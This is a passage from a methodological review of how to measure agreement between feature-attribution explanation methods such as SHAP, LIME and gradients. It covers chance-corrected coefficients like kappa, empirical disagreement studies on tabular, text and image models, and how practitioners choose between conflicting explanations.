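Many studies report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features in the two lists. Two top-three lists that share two features contain four distinct ones, so their Jaccard index is 0.5, while their feature agreement is 0.67. For lists of equal length, a feature agreement of o corresponds to a Jaccard index of o/(2 − o).

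*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) combines the Jaccard index with rank-biased overlap, which takes order into account. Rank-biased overlap is a weighted average of the share of features that two rankings have in common at depth 1 (the top feature), depth 2 (the top two) and so on, with weights that shrink with depth. In the example, the first five shares are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 4/5. The paper also measures the straight-line distance between two sets of scores, but warns that this distance can be small even when the top features differ.

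*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model. The two methods' top-ten lists shared eight features, an overlap of 0.80, but their top-three lists shared only one. LIME's most important feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The paper also reports a tau of 0.43 with a p-value of 0.18. Eight features with 20 of their 28 pairs in the same order would give both numbers, so the calculation seems to cover only the eight shared features. If so, it leaves out the worst disagreement, because home ownership was not in SHAP's top ten.

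*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) found a similar contrast in models that make predictions from gene activity. When it matched groups of models under LIME with groups under SHAP, their top 30 genes had a Jaccard index of 0.607, or about 23 genes in common. The cosine similarity of the groups' average raw scores was only 0.172, where 1 means the scores are proportional.

### Agreement by chance

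Two methods that rank d features at random will still agree to some extent. Each feature in the first method's top k has a probability of k/d of being in the second method's top k, so the expected feature agreement is k/d. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* compares the top five of the seven features in the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. Random rankings of those features would have an average feature agreement of 0.71, and any two rankings would score at least 0.6, because two sets of five features out of seven must share at least three. For the top five of the 20 features in the paper's German Credit data, the average for random rankings is 0.25.

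The other measures have different chance levels. The table assumes that each sign is positive or negative with equal probability.

| Measure | Chance level | Top 5 of 7 | Top 5 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | k/d | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Rank agreement | 1/d | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Sign agreement | k/(2d) | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Signed rank agreement | 1/(2d) | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
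| Rank correlation and Kendall's tau | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the paper's COMPAS results, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement tended to be higher than the other measures. Random rankings would produce the same pattern, so it does not show that the methods agree better about which features matter than about their order or signs.

### Cohen's kappa and its equivalent for top-k lists

Chance-corrected coefficients put agreement on a scale where 0 is the chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa does this for two raters who sort items into categories:

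κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the proportion of items that the raters put in the same category. Pₑ is the proportion we would expect if they had sorted the items independently, each using the categories as often as they actually did. To apply kappa to top-k lists, we treat the two methods as raters that sort every feature into "in the top k" or "not in the top k".

| | In method 2's top three | Not in method 2's top three |
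|---|---|---|
| **In method 1's top three** | 2 | 1 |
| **Not in method 1's top three** | 1 | 6 |

The methods agree on whether eight of the ten features belong in the top three, so Pₒ is 0.8. Each method puts 30% of the features in its top three, so by chance both would include a feature 9% of the time and both would exclude it 49% of the time. Pₑ is therefore 0.58, and kappa is 0.22/0.42 = 0.52, compared with a raw overlap of 0.67.

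When the lists have equal length, kappa has a simpler form. Let o be the feature agreement and q = k/d its chance level. The methods disagree on a proportion 2q(1 − o) of the features and would disagree on 2q(1 − q) by chance. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of these two, so

κ = (o − k/d) / (1 − k/d)

In the example, this gives (0.67 − 0.3)/0.7, or 0.52 again. If two top-five lists share four features, the raw overlap is 0.8, but kappa is 0.30 when there are seven features in total and 0.73 when there are 20.

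This formula is the same as an older index for feature selection. Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, wanted to know whether repeated runs of forward selection would choose the same features. Her index takes the number of shared features r, subtracts the number expected by chance, k²/d, and divides by the largest possible value of this difference:

(r − k²/d) / (k − k²/d) = (2 − 0.9) / (3 − 0.9) = 0.52

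Dividing the numerator and denominator by k gives the formula for kappa. Kuncheva illustrated the index with the same two rankings of ten features, which she treated as two runs of one selection procedure. When she generated ten random rankings, her index stayed near 0 for lists of any length, while the Jaccard index tended to rise as the lists got longer.

A single kappa from short lists is weak evidence, even though kappa corrects for chance. Two random top-three lists from ten features have an 18% chance of sharing at least two features, which gives a kappa of 0.52 or more. Researchers usually average over many predictions, which reduces the effect of chance overlaps.

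### More than two raters

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any number of raters, provided every item has the same number of ratings. It uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa, but Pₒ is the proportion of pairs of raters who agree, averaged over the items. Pₑ is the sum of the squared proportions of all ratings in each category.

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, found at least 15 measures of stability in the literature. They set out five properties that such a measure should have, including correction for chance, and proved that none of the 15 had all five. Their own measure uses M feature sets, each typically selected from a random resample of the data:

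Φ = 1 − (average of s²_f over the features) / [ (k̄/d)(1 − k̄/d) ]

Here k̄ is the average size of the sets, and s²_f = M/(M − 1) · p_f(1 − p_f) is the variance of feature f's selection, where p_f is the proportion of sets that contain f. A feature that is in every set or in none has a variance of 0. In the example, C and E each appear in one of the two sets and have a variance of 0.5, so the average variance over the ten features is 0.1 and Φ = 1 − 0.1/0.21 = 0.52.

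Nogueira and colleagues proved that Φ equals Kuncheva's index when all the sets have the same size, and that it equals Fleiss' kappa with two categories if the feature sets are treated as raters and the features as items. The equality with kappa holds because 2s²_f is the proportion of pairs of sets that disagree about feature f. Researchers can therefore use the confidence intervals and significance tests that statisticians had already worked out for Fleiss' kappa. A study that compares the top-k lists of several explanation methods can use the same formula, but the intervals require more care because they assume a large random sample of raters, and such a study uses a small number of deliberately chosen methods.

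The free-marginal version of kappa for several raters assumes that raters use every category equally often, so chance agreement, Pₑ, is always 0.5 when there are two categories. This is a poor assumption for top-k lists, where k fixes how many features are in the list. If two models each pick one of 42 features at random, they will agree on about 95% of the features, nearly all of them features that neither picked. Fleiss' kappa averages 0 in this case, but the free-marginal version averages 0.91. With 20 of the 42 features in each list, both versions average about 0.

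Spieker, Betten and colleagues (*Rashomon in the Streets*, 2025) used kappa to compare the top features of many models trained to predict driving actions, with up to 42 features in one group of models and 45 in the other. They say their chance term is based on the overall distribution of the categories "according to a uniform distribution", and they cite the free-marginal version of kappa. If they used that version, kappa would be high for very short lists and would fall as the lists got longer, even for unrelated models.

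### Krippendorff's alpha and Kendall's W

Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item. Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the data set, whichever items they belong to. The user chooses how to measure disagreement. For categories, it is 0 if two ratings match and 1 if they differ. For numbers, it is usually the squared difference. Alpha also works when some ratings are missing. Tomsett and colleagues used alpha in their study of saliency metrics.

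In the top-three example Dₒ is 0.2. The 20 ratings consist of six "in" and 14 "not in", so two ratings drawn at random differ with probability 2 · 6 · 14 / (20 · 19) = 0.44, and alpha is 0.55. This is slightly higher than kappa because the two ratings are drawn without replacement, and the difference disappears as the number of ratings grows. For the full rankings, alpha with squared differences is 0.64, close to the Spearman correlation of 0.62.

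Kendall's W is for several complete rankings. It adds up the ranks that each feature receives and measures how much these sums vary:

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

S is the sum of the squared deviations of the rank sums from their mean, m is the number of raters, and n is the number of features. If all the raters agree, the features have very different rank sums and W is 1. If the rank sums are all equal, W is 0.

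W is not corrected for chance. With two raters, W = (ρ + 1)/2, so uncorrelated rankings have a W of 0.5, and W is 0 only if one ranking is the reverse of the other. The example has a W of 0.81, which seems much better than its ρ of 0.62. For m raters, W = [1 + (m − 1)ρ̄]/m, where ρ̄ is the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of raters, so the chance level is 1/m. A W of 0.32 means an average correlation of 0.31 if there are 100 raters but −0.36 if there are two. Spieker and colleagues say a W of 0 means essentially random rankings, which is nearly right for large groups of models like theirs but not for two or three explanation methods.

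| Coefficient | Suitable data | Value expected by chance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, categories | 0 | 0.52 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more raters, categories, equal numbers of ratings | 0 | 0.52 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more raters, categories, ranks or numbers, gaps allowed | Close to 0 | 0.55 (top three), 0.64 (ranks) |
| Kendall's W | Two or more raters, complete rankings | 1/m | 0.81 |

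The average Spearman correlation is often easier to interpret than W for full rankings. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown also prove in *On the Use of Spearman's Rho* that this average is the natural measure of stability when the final ranking comes from averaging the ranks.

### Chance levels that have to be measured

All these chance levels assume that unrelated raters would be equally likely to pick any feature, but explanation methods can favour the same features for reasons that have nothing to do with the prediction. For example, gradient times input tends to give large scores to a column with large values in every case.

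*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) describes this problem for heart scans, where researchers measure how much an attribution map overlaps with a region marked by experts. Using the region's share of the image area as the chance level assumes that an uninformative map is spread evenly over the image. Maps from real models have a coarse spatial structure even when they carry no information about the particular scan. The paper therefore recommends estimating the chance level by scoring random maps with the same software, and finds that the result differs from the area share by an amount that varies with model type and patient group.

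We can check two attribution methods in a similar way by comparing method 1's scores for one applicant with method 2's scores for another. The average agreement over many such mismatched pairs is the chance level. If the methods agree no better on the same applicant than on different ones, their agreement does not reflect anything specific to the individual predictions.

### Choosing k

The length of the lists is usually set by convention, although it affects both the raw agreement and the agreement expected by chance. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) instead sets the length from the attribution scores. It compares six attribution methods on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The inputs averaged 21 tokens, and human annotators had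 highlighted about four tokens in each as reasons for the correct answer.

Their procedure selects each token whose score is a peak, meaning that it is higher than the scores of both neighbouring tokens and above the sentence average. The number of peaks is k. This can leave out a high-scoring word next to an even higher-scoring one, and include a lower-scoring word whose neighbours score lower still. Partition SHAP averaged 4.5 peaks per input, and Integrated Gradients averaged 7.3.

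With a fixed k, LIME, Partition SHAP and the plain gradient generally agreed most with the other methods, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed least. Dynamic k mainly raised agreement for these last two, and the advantage of the first three disappeared. For gradient times input, agreement was 0.10 higher with dynamic k than with a fixed k of 1, but only 0.02 higher than with a fixed k of 4 and 0.01 higher than with 5. For Integrated Gradients, the largest gain was 0.04, compared with a fixed k of 2. Neither method gained anything compared with a fixed k above 5.

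Some of the improvement may come from longer lists. Kamp and colleagues' agreement score takes every token that at least one method selected and averages the proportion of methods that selected it. Two methods that share no tokens therefore score 0.5. Two random lists from a 21-token sentence would score 0.56 on average with four tokens each and 0.60 with seven, so gains of a few hundredths are hard to interpret without a correction for chance. The study shows that a poorly chosen k can exaggerate how much some methods disagree, but it gives little reason to prefer dynamic k to a sensible fixed value. When human highlights are not available, the number of peaks may help in choosing that value.

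### The kappa paradox

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on nearly everything, if one category is much more common than the other. Researchers call this the kappa paradox. In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (Unterbusch, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2023), pairs of annotators decided whether each of 485 app reviews expressed a need for an explanation.

| | Rater 1: no need | Rater 1: need |
|---|---|---|
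| **Rater 2: no need** | 448 | 17 |
| **Rater 2: need** | 7 | 13 |

The annotators agreed on 95% of the reviews, but kappa was 0.495. Both chose "no need" for most reviews, so they would have agreed on 90% by chance. Kappa measures how much of the remaining 10% they achieved. If the two categories had been equally common, the same 95% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.90.

Unterbusch and colleagues conclude that kappa isn't meaningful here and rely on Gwet's AC1 instead. AC1 has the same form as kappa but sets chance agreement, Pₑ, to 2π(1 − π), where π is the average proportion of positive ratings, so Pₑ is small when one category is rare. Their AC1 was 0.945, and they judge their labels reliable.

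The kappa of 0.495 nevertheless reflects a real weakness. Of the 37 reviews in which at least one annotator saw a need for an explanation, both saw it in only 13. The percentage agreement of 0.945 comes mostly from reviews that neither annotator marked, so kappa is the better guide for someone who wants to find the rare reviews that express a need. Reporting agreement separately for each category would make this clear.

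The case for kappa is even stronger with top-k lists. Suppose two methods each select five words from a text of 100 words and have none in common. They agree on 90% of the words because neither selected them, and AC1 is 0.89. Kappa is −0.05, which correctly reflects the lack of overlap. For lists of equal length, kappa is a rescaled overlap that approaches the raw overlap as k becomes small compared with the number of features, d, so the many features outside both lists don't inflate it.

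### Labels for kappa values

Researchers often describe kappa values in words using a scale by Landis and Koch. Unterbusch and colleagues list its labels as no agreement or slight agreement (up to 0.20), fair (up to 0.40), moderate (up to 0.60), substantial (up to 0.80) and almost perfect (above 0.80). Nogueira and colleagues use a scale by Fleiss, on which values below 0.40 are poor, those from 0.40 to 0.75 are intermediate to good, and higher ones are excellent. A kappa of 0.38 is therefore fair on the first scale and poor on the second.

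The labels also fit short lists badly. Two top-three lists from ten features can share zero, one, two or three features, which gives kappas of −0.43, 0.05, 0.52 and 1, so no single comparison can be rated "fair" or "substantial". When each list contains five of the seven COMPAS features, kappa can only be −0.40, 0.30 or 1, so a difference of one feature changes the label from "almost perfect" to "fair".

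A cut-off is easier to defend if it has been tested for a particular decision. Kuncheva suggested combining the rankings from all the runs when her index is at least 0.5, and using the best single run when it is lower. This rule picked the better option in eight of ten data sets, although she described the experiment as exploratory. The words "moderate" and "substantial" are not linked in this way to what a lender or an auditor should do with two explanations.

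### Correlated features

Overlap measures treat every feature as distinct, so two lists can appear to disagree when they contain nearly the same information. If one list contains monthly income, debt and age, and the other contains annual income, debt and age, their feature agreement is only 0.67.

*Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) describes the resulting problem for feature selection as vote splitting. When two features are equally good, low-noise measurements of the same hidden quantity, lasso tends to choose only one, with equal probability for each. Across 100 subsamples, it might select monthly and annual income 50 times each, and a weaker feature with no near-copy 70 times. The weaker feature then ranks first, even though every run selected one of the income columns. The paper proves that vote splitting can push the better predictors down the ranking.

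Attribution scores can split in the same way. If income contributes 4 points to a score and debt contributes 3, income ranks first in a model that reads only monthly income. In a model that averages the two income columns, each column gets 2 points, so debt ranks first. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* suggests that something similar may happen in its gene models, where the strength of the training penalty may change how weight is divided between overlapping features. The explanations would then differ because the features are correlated, not because the models rely on distinct mechanisms.

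One remedy is to compare groups of correlated features. *MCIR* (2026), which proposes an attribution method of that name for dependent features, tested how stable several methods' top 30 features were when it used only part of the data. With 20% of the data, MCIR had a Jaccard index of 0.585 and a competitor, PCIR, had 0.673. After correlated features were grouped, MCIR was ahead, with 0.641 to PCIR's 0.617. With 60% of the data, PCIR was ahead on both measures. The paper treats the two measures as complementary because features correlated above a threshold may differ in function or causes.

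Measured agreement also depends on how researchers adjust for similar features. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) calculated several adjusted measures for all 16,384 possible pairs of feature sets drawn from seven features. All of them differed strongly from the unadjusted measure, and the one without a correction for chance also differed strongly from the other adjusted measures. Correcting for chance is especially important after features are grouped, because there are fewer groups than features. If 20 features form ten groups and each list covers five groups, the overlap expected by chance is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for lists of five individual features.

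Grouping is reasonable when the lists come from separately trained models and the question is whether the models use similar information. But when both lists explain the same model, grouping can hide an error. If a lender's model reads only monthly income, an explanation that attributes the refusal to annual income is wrong about the model, but a measure that groups the two features would count it as agreeing with an explanation that attributes the refusal to monthly income.

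## How far explanation methods disagree in practice

People who explain models as part of their job often find that two methods disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* reports interviews with 25 people from three American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always apply more than one explanation method to the same prediction, and 21 said they had often run into disagreement. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another. The researchers recruited through the companies' explainability groups, and all 25 already used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work, so data scientists in general may notice disagreement less often.

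Interviews can't show how large the disagreements are, so the paper also measures them on four data sets.

| Data set | Cases | Features | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,937 criminal defendants | 7 | Logistic regression, neural network, random forest, gradient-boosted trees |
| German Credit | 1,000 loan applicants | 20 | The same four types |
| AG News | 127,600 news sentences on four topics | Words | LSTM, a neural network that reads words in order |
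| ImageNet | 1.4 million photographs in 1,000 categories | Pixels or image regions | ResNet-18, a convolutional network |

The researchers applied six methods, which make 15 pairs: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The gradient-based methods don't work on models built from decision trees, so for those the study compares only LIME with KernelSHAP. For methods that rely on samples, the researchers added samples until the explanations stopped changing much, or used far more than earlier work recommended. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain much of the disagreement they found.

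### Seven features

The most detailed results are for the neural network trained on COMPAS. The network predicts whether a commercial risk tool rated a defendant as low or high risk, using features such as age, race and number of prior crimes. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative on multiple predictions, so the two methods tended to rank the seven features in opposite orders on those predictions.

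This result shows that almost any pair of methods can disagree sharply, but not that they usually do. The test set contained 1,198 predictions, and a pair that disagreed this badly on just a few would still count among the 14. Two unrelated rankings would have a negative correlation about half the time.

Some pairs of methods did agree consistently, whichever measure or list length the researchers used. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Agreement between methods from different pairs was much weaker. This split matches a difference in the formulas, since of the four, only gradient times input and Integrated Gradients multiply by the feature's value or its distance from the baseline.

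The study also varied k, the number of top features compared. Rank agreement, the share of top features that both methods gave the same rank, fell as k grew. The level expected by chance is the same for any k, so the methods must have matched more often at the top of the list than further down. A lender who needs only the main reason for a decision would therefore see less disagreement than one who needs five reasons in order.

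The paper treats disagreement as non-trivial if the rank correlation is below 0.5 or any of the other measures is below 0.75. For the top five of seven features, the 0.75 threshold is very lenient for feature agreement and strict for rank agreement. Random rankings have an average feature agreement of 0.71, so a pair that averaged 0.75 would be only 13% of the way from chance to perfect agreement (a kappa of 0.13). The chance level for rank agreement is 0.14, so a score of 0.75 would be 71% of the way.

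### Words and image regions

For the news sentences, the researchers compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of the average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure counts a word as a match only if both methods give it the same rank, so a word ranked third by one and fourth by the other is a mismatch, even though both put it near the top. The paper therefore overstates the disagreement when it describes these scores as disagreement on over 90% of the top features. With about 44 words in a sentence, random rankings would have a rank agreement of only 0.02.

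Feature agreement is a better guide to whether the methods pick the same words. It was 0.61 for the plain gradient and gradient times input, or about seven shared words out of 11. Two random lists would share a quarter of their words, so this corresponds to a kappa of 0.48. This was among the better results.

LIME's average rank correlation with the other five methods was 0.27, and KernelSHAP's was 0.11, compared with 0 for random rankings. The methods' rankings therefore had a little in common. Softer measures, including one that gives partial credit for nearby ranks, showed slightly less disagreement.

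Agreement was both highest and lowest on the photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of each image, taken from maps that outline its objects. Their average rank correlation was 0.90, their feature agreement was 0.95, and their sign agreement was 0.92. The gradient methods scored individual pixels, and the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, no better than for random rankings. The paper reports similarly strong disagreement for the other pairs of gradient methods.

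### Two approximations of the same values

Many of these disagreements are between methods that try to compute different quantities, so comparing methods with the same target is more revealing. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) included such a comparison, between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. Both approximate SHAP's values, but Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. The study also compared both with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and scores derived from attention weights. An earlier workshop paper from the same project, *Order in the Court* (2021), found that in most cases none of these methods agreed.

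Neely and colleagues explained the predictions of two kinds of language model, a BiLSTM and DistilBERT. A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions. DistilBERT is a compact transformer, the type of network used in today's large language models. They trained each model on five data sets. Two contain film reviews, which the model classifies as positive or negative. SST-2 consists of single sentences, and IMDb of longer reviews. The other three contain pairs of texts. In MNLI and SNLI, the model classifies how two sentences are logically related, and in Quora it predicts whether two questions are duplicates.

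For each data set, they trained three copies of the model from different random starts, explained 500 test inputs per copy, and ranked every token in each input. The table gives the average Kendall's tau, with DistilBERT first and the BiLSTM second.

| Data set | Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | LIME and Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
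| SST-2 | 0.04 / 0.81 | 0.50 / 0.97 | 0.45 / 0.87 | 0.29 / 0.50 |
| IMDb | 0.11 / 0.70 | 0.55 / 0.94 | 0.48 / 0.86 | 0.11 / 0.65 |
| MNLI | 0.18 / 0.40 | 0.48 / 0.81 | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.18 / 0.33 |
| SNLI | 0.09 / 0.22 | 0.39 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.15 / 0.27 |
| Quora | 0.05 / 0.24 | 0.47 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.14 / 0.21 |

On DistilBERT, the two approximations of SHAP had a Kendall's tau of only 0.04 to 0.18. A tau of 0.04 means they put 52% of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected from random rankings. If both are estimating the same Shapley values, at least one must have the ranking badly wrong.

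Methods that share an implementation agreed far more closely. Integrated Gradients correlated with Grad-SHAP at 0.39 to 0.55 on DistilBERT, and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP at 0.45 to 0.60. Agreement therefore depended more on how the methods do their calculations than on what they are meant to calculate. Even so, two methods with a tau of 0.5 rank a quarter of the token pairs in opposite orders.

Tau counts the order of unimportant tokens as much as the order of important ones, so it can be low for a sentence even when methods agree on an important token. For one film-review sentence in the paper, almost every method highlighted the word "technically", yet the average tau was 0.01. But Neely and colleagues also calculated Pearson correlations, which depend mostly on the largest scores, and report similar results, so unimportant tokens probably don't explain the low averages.

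LIME's scores may contain some sampling noise, because the researchers fitted each explanation to 1,000 variants of the input, and IMDb reviews could contain up to 240 tokens. But noise can't be the main reason for LIME's poor agreement on DistilBERT, because with the same number of variants, LIME's correlation with Integrated Gradients on IMDb was 0.65 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT.

Attention correlated weakly with every attribution method, between 0.01 and 0.32 across the two models. Earlier researchers had used such weak correlations to argue that attention doesn't explain a model's predictions. The DistilBERT results cast doubt on that argument, because DeepLIFT agreed better with attention than with LIME, Integrated Gradients or Grad-SHAP on all five data sets. If weak agreement with DeepLIFT meant that attention had failed as an explanation, most of the established methods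 would have failed too.

### Credit risk and large language models

More recently, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* compared SHAP with LIME on a more elaborate credit model, using data on 32,581 loan applications. The model combined the predictions of four gradient-boosting models and a neural network. The two methods' top-ten lists shared eight features.

The paper concludes that SHAP and LIME agree on which features matter but not on their order. The agreement on features is weaker than it looks, because the model has only 17 input columns. Two random top-ten lists would share about six features on average, and at least eight about 5% of the time. Correcting for chance reduces the overlap of 0.80 to a kappa of 0.51. The reported rank correlation (tau = 0.43) seems to cover only the eight shared features, which are too few to show whether the correlation is real.

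These figures also seem to describe average importance over many applicants. The researchers computed SHAP scores for 100 applications and LIME scores for 50, and reported a single overall overlap. Two methods can agree on averages and still produce different explanations for an individual applicant, so the result isn't directly comparable with the COMPAS results, which measure agreement on each prediction.

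Averages of absolute scores also hide the direction of an effect. The attribution for income had its most common sign in only 53% of the applications. The paper treats this as evidence of instability, but a perfectly stable method could also produce a split close to half and half. SHAP compares each applicant with a sample of other applicants, so if higher income lowers the risk of default, income should count in favour of people who earn more than usual and against people who earn less. To detect instability, one would have to check whether the sign changes for the same applicant when the method or the random sample changes.

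The masking test by Tan and colleagues gives indirect evidence that explanation methods disagree on large language models. On average, changing the model's preference took about twice as many masked tokens with the plain gradient's ranking as with AttnLRP's, so the two methods must have ranked the tokens differently in at least some of the failures. The averages don't show how often the rankings differed or by how much.

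### Features, model complexity and units

Across these studies, explanation methods tend to disagree more when there are more features, the model is more complex or the units are finer. The evidence is strongest for model complexity.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* found lower rank agreement on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS, which has seven. It suggests that a match is less likely when there are more possible rankings. This is also true of random rankings, whose rank agreement is 0.05 with 20 features and 0.14 with seven. The data sets could therefore differ by up to 0.09 even if the methods were equally good at finding common features in both. The same caution applies to the paper's finding that methods disagree more on text than on tables, at least for measures that aren't corrected for chance.

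The text data sets don't show a simple effect of length either. IMDb reviews are longer than the single sentences in SST-2, yet on the BiLSTM, LIME agreed better with Integrated Gradients on IMDb, with a correlation of 0.65 against 0.50 on SST-2. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agreed better on SST-2, at 0.87 against 0.73 on IMDb. The type of task made a bigger difference. On the three data sets with pairs of texts, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT correlated at only 0.25 to 0.50. DistilBERT showed no clear difference between tasks with single texts and tasks with pairs.

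Model complexity is easier to study, because researchers can train different models on the same data, which keeps the features and therefore the chance levels the same. On both COMPAS and German Credit, the methods disagreed at least as much on the neural network as on logistic regression. The network was no more accurate, however, with test accuracy of 73% on COMPAS and 64% on German Credit, compared with 75% and 65% for logistic regression. Some of the extra disagreement may therefore have arisen because the network had learned an erratic function, which a better-trained network of the same size might not have learned.

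The comparison by Neely and colleagues is more one-sided. They compared ten pairs of attribution methods on five data sets, and tau was lower on DistilBERT than on the BiLSTM in all 50 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, however, because several of the methods are closely related. Besides being more complex, DistilBERT had been pretrained on a large body of text, and it combines information from different words in a different way. The results show that agreement measured on one architecture may not carry over to another, and they fit the idea that complexity is part of the reason.

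A more complex model can have more of the interactions and nonlinear effects that make explanation methods disagree, but complexity doesn't always make them disagree. ResNet-18 is far more complex than the COMPAS network, yet LIME and KernelSHAP agreed very closely on it when they scored image regions.

The contrast between regions and pixels is the main evidence about how units affect agreement, but the comparison also changes the methods. LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90 on regions, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 on pixels. Those two gradient methods also disagreed on COMPAS, which has no pixels, so the choice of methods must account for part of the gap. But the other gradient pairs also disagreed strongly on pixels, including pairs that agreed on COMPAS, so finer units plausibly add to the disagreement. A fairer test would add up each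 gradient method's pixel scores within every region and then compare the same methods at both levels.

### How practitioners choose

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* studied how people choose between explanations that disagree, with 13 participants from universities and 12 from companies. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for predictions by the COMPAS network. The researchers had picked pairs with high disagreement according to their measures, but in 32% of the answers, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely agreed.

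Participants who saw some disagreement then chose the explanation they would rely on, or answered that it depended. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of disagreements and gradient times input in 7.0%, presumably counting only cases where the method was one of the two shown. Most pairs produced no consensus because many participants declined to choose, but those who did choose usually picked the same method.

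Their reasons for choosing an explanation had little to do with the network. In 33% of cases they cited a method's theory, its stability or how recently it was published, and in 23% they considered LIME and SHAP better suited to tabular data. In another 32%, they chose the explanation that matched their intuition about which features should matter. Relying on intuition is risky when the purpose is to find faults in a model. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might indicate biased data. If the network did rely on race, anyone who rejected that explanation because it looked wrong would have rejected the more informative of the two.

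The study also produced a widely quoted figure, that 86% of practitioners use ad hoc rules or don't know how to resolve disagreements. The denominator is much smaller than the 25 participants:

- Of the 25, 20 had used explanation methods in their work.
- One of these 20 declined to answer further questions because they were not a practitioner.
- Of the remaining 19, 14 said they encountered disagreements in their daily work. Three of the other five said they had not really paid attention to the issue.
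- Of the 14, seven used personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method or the one that was easiest to implement. Five described no method and expressed uncertainty, and two proposed a measure such as fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches the model's behaviour.

The 86% is therefore 12 people out of 14. Even if the 14 were a random sample of practitioners who encounter disagreement, the true share could be from about 60% to 96%. They were volunteers from explainability groups and probably knew more about the methods than most users do, yet only two of them suggested checking the explanations against a measure of quality.

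## The view that agreement supports an explanation and should be sought

Many people would trust an explanation more if a second method gave the same one, because each method has its own weaknesses. LIME's scores can depend on the random variants it drew, occlusion's scores on the value that replaces a feature, and gradient scores on the slope of the model's output at a single point. If all three give a word a high score, none of these weaknesses is likely to be the whole reason.

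Another argument for agreement is practical. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* argues that when methods agree, a practitioner's choice of method matters less, so the interpretation is less subjective. In the loan case, if both methods gave the same two reasons, the lender couldn't pick the more convenient list. Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, add that conflicting explanations can make people distrust the prediction as well as the explanations.

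The practical case doesn't show that an agreed explanation is accurate, since a regulator could remove the lender's choice just as well by prescribing a single method. The argument about weaknesses concerns accuracy, but it assumes that the methods don't share a weakness. Grad-SHAP and Integrated Gradients, for example, share much of their calculation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between LIME and a gradient.

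### Agreement as a test of attention

Using agreement as a test goes back to a dispute about attention weights. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied these weights mainly in a BiLSTM, which turns each word of a text into an internal state that also reflects the surrounding words. The attention mechanism gives each state a weight, and the model bases its prediction on the weighted average of the states. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map over the text.

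Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of feature importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested the correlation on each text as follows:

1. Compute the attention weight of every word.
2. Hold the attention weights fixed and compute the size of the prediction's gradient with respect to each word.
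3. Delete each word in turn and record how much the prediction changes.
4. Compute Kendall's tau between the attention weights and the gradients, and between the attention weights and the changes from deletion.

On the BiLSTM, the average tau across data sets and classes ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and deletion. Gradients and deletion agreed more with each other than either did with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average.

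In a simpler model, where each word's state depends only on that word, tau between attention and gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. The difference probably arises because an attention weight in a BiLSTM belongs to a state that mixes information from several words, whereas gradients and deletion score single words.

Jain and Wallace considered gradients and deletion insufficient for interpreting a model, but pointed out that these scores at least have a known meaning. This makes their test stronger than one that only counts how many methods agree. A deletion score shows how the model behaves when a word is missing, so if attention weights don't track it, they are a poor guide to that behaviour.

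Jain and Wallace also looked for alternative attention weights that left the prediction unchanged. For one negative film review, the model gave a lot of weight to the word "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the model's output stayed at 0.01. They concluded that a heat map highlighting "waste" would be misleading.

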